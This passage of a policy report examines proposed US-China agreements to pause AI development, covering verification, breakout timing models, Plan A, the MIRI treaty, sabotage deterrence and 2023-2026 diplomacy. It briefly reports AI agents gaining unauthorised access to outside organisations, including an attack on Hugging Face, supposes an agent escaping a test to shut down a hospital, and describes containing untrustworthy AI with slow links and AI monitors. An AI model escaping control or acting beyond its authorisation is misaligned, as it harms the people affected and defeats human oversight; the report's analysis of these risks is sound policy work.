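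Baker and colleagues want equipment that both sides have examined and that reveals as little as possible beyond whether the operator kept the rules. This could protect models and data, but not the data centre's location. Countries can also choose limits that outsiders can check from a distance. The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, covered silos and submarines, which satellites could count. A cap on very large data centres would work similarly, although it would not cover small ones.

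### How long would there be to respond?

Detecting cheating is useful only if there is still time to respond. A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty therefore treated timely countermeasures as a separate requirement, alongside collecting information and judging how much any cheating mattered.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* applies this idea to a *breakout*, in which a country secretly starts again after agreeing to stop. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks out later has more of it and catches up faster. In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it breaks out at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it breaks out two years later, even though the gap in ability has not changed.

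Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter a breakout. Each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1 and a successful breakout at 3.2. If one country breaks out and its rival notices in time, the rival restarts and both are racing again. If the chance of getting caught is 32 percent, breaking out is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement.

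The inspectors have to reach that 32 percent before the follower catches up, so they need more resources the shorter the catch-up time is. But neither country will put more than 1.5 into monitoring, because that is all it gains by pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Most a country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
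| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds 1.5 and the agreement is no longer worthwhile. The next table shows how that time changes when Gan changes the example.

| Change | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
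| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. The model stops applying at 31.8 months. Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months, so after 31.8 months the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

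Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. The second assumption is doubtful because, in Gan's simulation, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart after 36 months and still finish first. A breakout would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead.

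The result also depends on beliefs about the danger. The payoffs assume that a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If Gan uses the 80 percent from the rest of the paper, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible. An agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance is 28 percent, the countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

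Even in the main example, a country that broke out would succeed 68 percent of the time. The monitoring is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a government that cared more about safety than cost would want far more of it. Gan also leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. If governments weighed that danger as heavily as the cost of monitoring, the total burden would double and the agreement could not start.

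The catch-up time shrinks because countries keep adding computing power. A limit on making new chips would slow this, and if computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. An agreement that also froze chip supplies could therefore last much longer, but it would cost chip makers and their customers far more.

### What would keep both countries in?

The main reason to stay in a pause is that a race is dangerous for both sides. Gan calculates that a joint pause of 24 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both countries instead continue until they finish, the same pause would cut the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

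The countries also have to agree on who gives up what, and when. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which Stalin turned down, would have created an international atomic authority with the power to inspect and punish. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it objected to losing its veto over punishments. Each side feared a period in which only it would be exposed.

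A pause in AI could raise a similar dispute. If both countries froze at their present levels, China would stay behind, but if China were allowed to catch up first, America would lose its lead. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would end America's lead, so they have to persuade Americans that superintelligence is more dangerous than parity with China.

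Other countries need reasons to join too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Richer members later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and eventually every country joined. The MIRI treaty would also restrict countries that stayed out, since only members could own or run large numbers of advanced AI chips. But companies could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals at fairly modest cost, while nobody has a substitute to offer a government that wants superintelligence.

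Cheating on the protocol was also easier to detect than secret AI training would be, because banned gases can be measured in the atmosphere, while AI training leaves no such trace. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, scientists measured the increase and traced much of it to eastern China.

Even a good agreement can collapse when relations worsen. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal little more than two years after it took effect. Alexander concludes that a pause in AI should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before political changes end it.

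### Plan A and the MIRI treaty

Both proposals start with the United States and China and rely on finding the world's AI chips. They differ most on how far AI should advance before development stops.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | AI above a shared ceiling, which rises until AI matches top human experts | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence |
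| **Timing** | Agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | As soon as possible, perhaps for decades |
| **Chips** | Nearly all in data centres that both countries inspect | All groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in monitored sites |
| **Research** | Open to inspection by others | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence |
| **When it ends** | When people can trust AI systems enough to build stronger ones | When experts agree that they know how to make superintelligence safe |

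Plan A would spread development that might otherwise happen in one year over "maybe a decade or so", as Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026). The two countries would use human-level AI to do safety research at an enormous scale. They would keep it in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and other AI systems would monitor everything it did.

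Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble because the first human-level systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem quickly. Such systems could also speed up AI research, so governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. If they are right, Plan A stops too late. But their own treaty has to last much longer, and without help from stronger AI, human researchers might need all of that time.

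The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. According to Alexander, the project calculates that a country would need more than ten years to turn a hidden share of that size into a decisive strategic advantage. This is another reason not to wait for decades under Plan A. The ten-year estimate is uncertain, because a new training method could make the hidden chips much more useful.

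Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a danger closely related to Gan's clock. If the deal broke down after years of progress in chips and AI, the race that followed would be much faster than one that started today. Someone who already expects a race to kill everyone loses little by accepting this risk. But if the chance of extinction without a deal is only 10 percent, a failed Plan A could make things a lot worse. Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to stop either side from using its stock of chips to win the race.

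*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see what everyone was doing, but not how they would decide what to allow. One of the plan's authors replied on LessWrong that openness would be a big improvement even if countries had to settle each case as it came up. The MIRI treaty has a clearer structure, with an executive council led by America and China. It also has fixed numbers, which leave less to argue about. But Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it, and suggest starting with measures to build trust.

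### Could threats of sabotage replace an agreement?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had just urged Trump to win the "AI War", proposed a way to restrain rival states without a treaty. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project. They might secretly spoil a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, in the worst case, bomb the building. Fear of sabotage would deter states from trying, much as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

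This approach needs no inspectors and no trust. Its supporters say it already describes the world, because powerful states would always try to stop a rival from becoming invincible.

Critics doubt that states would know enough about each other's AI projects to use such threats well. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists their main objections: AI projects are hard to observe, the limits on what would justify an attack are unclear, and the conflict could escalate. Everyone can tell when a nuclear missile has exploded, but a government might not notice that a rival's AI had started to improve itself rapidly. It could also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, as American analysts once mistook a few Soviet missiles for hundreds.

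The threat may not be believable either. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, so the owner might doubt that a rival would do it. Secret sabotage is less risky, but it might delay a project by only a few weeks, and the owner could then move the project somewhere better protected. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one. Inspections would show both sides what they were threatening to attack. The MIRI treaty lets members disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

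In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest reducing a rival's reasons to attack. The United States would try to show that it would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could, for example, make public promises or build respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems. Patell and Guest admit that such promises are hard to believe, because a country that became vastly more powerful could ignore the consequences of breaking its word, and a later president might want to. But a rival unsure whether AI will bring dominance may need only a little reassurance. They also note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is.

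### Would a pause concentrate power or drive AI into secrecy?

Governments would gain new powers under either plan. They would know who owned advanced chips and, under the MIRI treaty, would track AI researchers. America and China would largely decide how every other country could use AI.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is far away or impossible, the treaty would give governments more power and offer little in return. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules in Plan A would hardly affect ordinary people, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and no phone or home computer contains one.

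This is a good answer for the first few years. But if training keeps getting cheaper by a factor of three each year, dangerous work will eventually be possible on ordinary computers. Governments would then have to monitor those computers, restrict research or let the agreement lapse. Scher and colleagues favour restricting research, partly because they find monitoring home computers morally unacceptable. Baker and colleagues suggest protections against abuse, such as limiting inspections to large data centres and requiring several parties to approve any punishment.

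A pause could also push AI work into secret military projects, as Bostrom fears. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for many years while publicly supporting a ban on such weapons. A secret AI project would be harder to run, because it would have to do without most of the country's chips and could not recruit openly. But it might have fewer safety checks than the commercial work it replaced, and outside researchers could not examine its models.

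An exemption for the armed forces would make this problem much worse, because a government could move its best chips and researchers into military data centres. Inspectors would therefore need access to those sites too, even though those are the sites governments least want a rival to see.

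## How far have the United States and China got?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. None of their agreements so far limits how fast either country develops AI, even for a few months.

### From Woodside to Peru

President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, these were the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, and Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The presidents committed only to further talks between officials.

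American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent a large delegation with high hopes, but the Chinese treated the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic. They soon turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". He also thought they found losing control of AI too abstract to worry about, because they were less interested than Americans in building AGI. The newspaper names only American officials, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

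In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by agreeing to this, since neither had much reason to give that decision to a machine. They also did not rule out AI that detects an attack or advises a president how to respond. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the statement mainly as "a breaking of the seal". He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem interested.

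### How the talks restarted

The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. Before Trump's state visit to China that spring, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

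On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). This was the countries' first dialogue on AI only within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026), although China's commerce ministry called it their first dialogue on AI.

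Four days later, just before he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. By the end of the following day, he and Xi had agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments published separate accounts. In the table, the American account comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese account comes from *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Global Times, 2026).

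| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A communication channel between the two countries | The same |
| **Terminology** | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Still says "artificial intelligence" |

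The commitments are nearly identical, but the governments disagree about where the talks should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026), but he did not say that these should include a limit on the speed of AI development.

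Bessent has suggested practical subjects for later talks, including what to do about AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a November speech, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also said he expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would help with a later agreement to slow down, because each side would need to trust the other's measurements.

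### What happened in November?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". This was a change from September, when he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails will be or when the two countries will negotiate them. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions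 of dollars of value.

Bessent reported the most specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. However, neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

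An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but provides little protection. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under wartime pressure could rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The American and Chinese armed forces both want to use AI to act faster. Liao says this is a Chinese aim, and Pete Hegseth announced an American Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

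It is unclear whether the dialogue held the separate exchange promised for November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But the AsiaOne, KJZZ and VOA reports on Shenzhen cover only what the presidents and Bessent said, and do not mention a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working yet, since Bessent said shortly before the summit that the countries were still establishing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

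### What can an incident channel do?

An incident channel can help prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect the American government. If American officials have already called to explain what happened and how to stop the agent, China has less reason to retaliate.

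The countries have not said which incidents would justify a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack on a hospital. The trigger Triolo describes could produce many calls, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

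Triolo says both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A government can't warn a rival about an accident it hasn't heard of, and even the company responsible may not know at first. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company didn't discover that its agents were probably responsible until a week after they had finished.

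The other side also has to believe the warning. A government could attack a rival on purpose and then use the channel to call the attack an accident. To prove that an incident really was an accident, a government might have to share records that reveal how a company's most advanced systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis will depend on how well the two countries protect such information.

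Even a perfect channel for reporting accidents would not limit the speed of AI development, because a country could report every accident within the hour and still develop AI as fast as it could. Countries that agreed to slow down would need to know about each other's progress, such as new training runs.

The channel might affect speed indirectly, by changing what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues found that a race turns into a stag hunt as states become more afraid of losing control of AI, and regular warnings from a rival might increase that fear. Mythos had a similar effect on the Trump administration.

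### Why each side distrusts the other

China's main complaint has hardly changed since Geneva. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Because China is losing access to chips, it has some reason to suspect that American safety proposals are also meant to hold it back.

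Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent made a similar point to CNBC after the summit, saying "We must stay ahead" and arguing that leading American developers were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

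Americans fear that China would use negotiations to catch up. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI and thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different strategy. The Los Angeles Times describes a worry that Beijing would use its weaker position to win concessions, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. The White House has accused Chinese groups of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

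The heads of several Chinese developers say that they, like American companies, want to build AGI. If only American companies were trying to build it, China would have a strong argument that the United States could remove most of the danger by restraining them.

Both sides could be right to be suspicious, because any limit on development would either preserve America's lead or shrink it. An incident channel does not affect who is ahead, which is probably why the two countries could agree on one so quickly.

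### Are small steps worth taking?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Campbell (2026) also considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*.

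But McGuire thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests the countries start by explaining how they see the dangers and what each can do at home. This would be useful even without much trust, because a country that learns from its rival's accident can make its own systems safer whatever the rival does next.

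Events since 2023 partly support both views. The dialogue that Biden began lapsed when Trump took office, so confidence built by one administration may not last into the next. But the idea of human control survived the change of president and, if Bessent's account is right, now covers far more than nuclear weapons.

Some people compare the new channel to the Cold War hotline, which is also a mixed precedent. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after both had built huge numbers of them. If AI diplomacy took nine years to get from a hotline to a limit, that would be too late if superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect.

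### The United Nations and other forums

Wider forums have not limited the speed of AI development either. On 23 September Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Verification would be the most useful of these for a later slowdown. But that week Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution. According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

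China is more enthusiastic about international institutions, but its proposals are mainly about access to AI. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Countries that joined to get more AI would probably be reluctant to support a pause unless they could keep using existing models.
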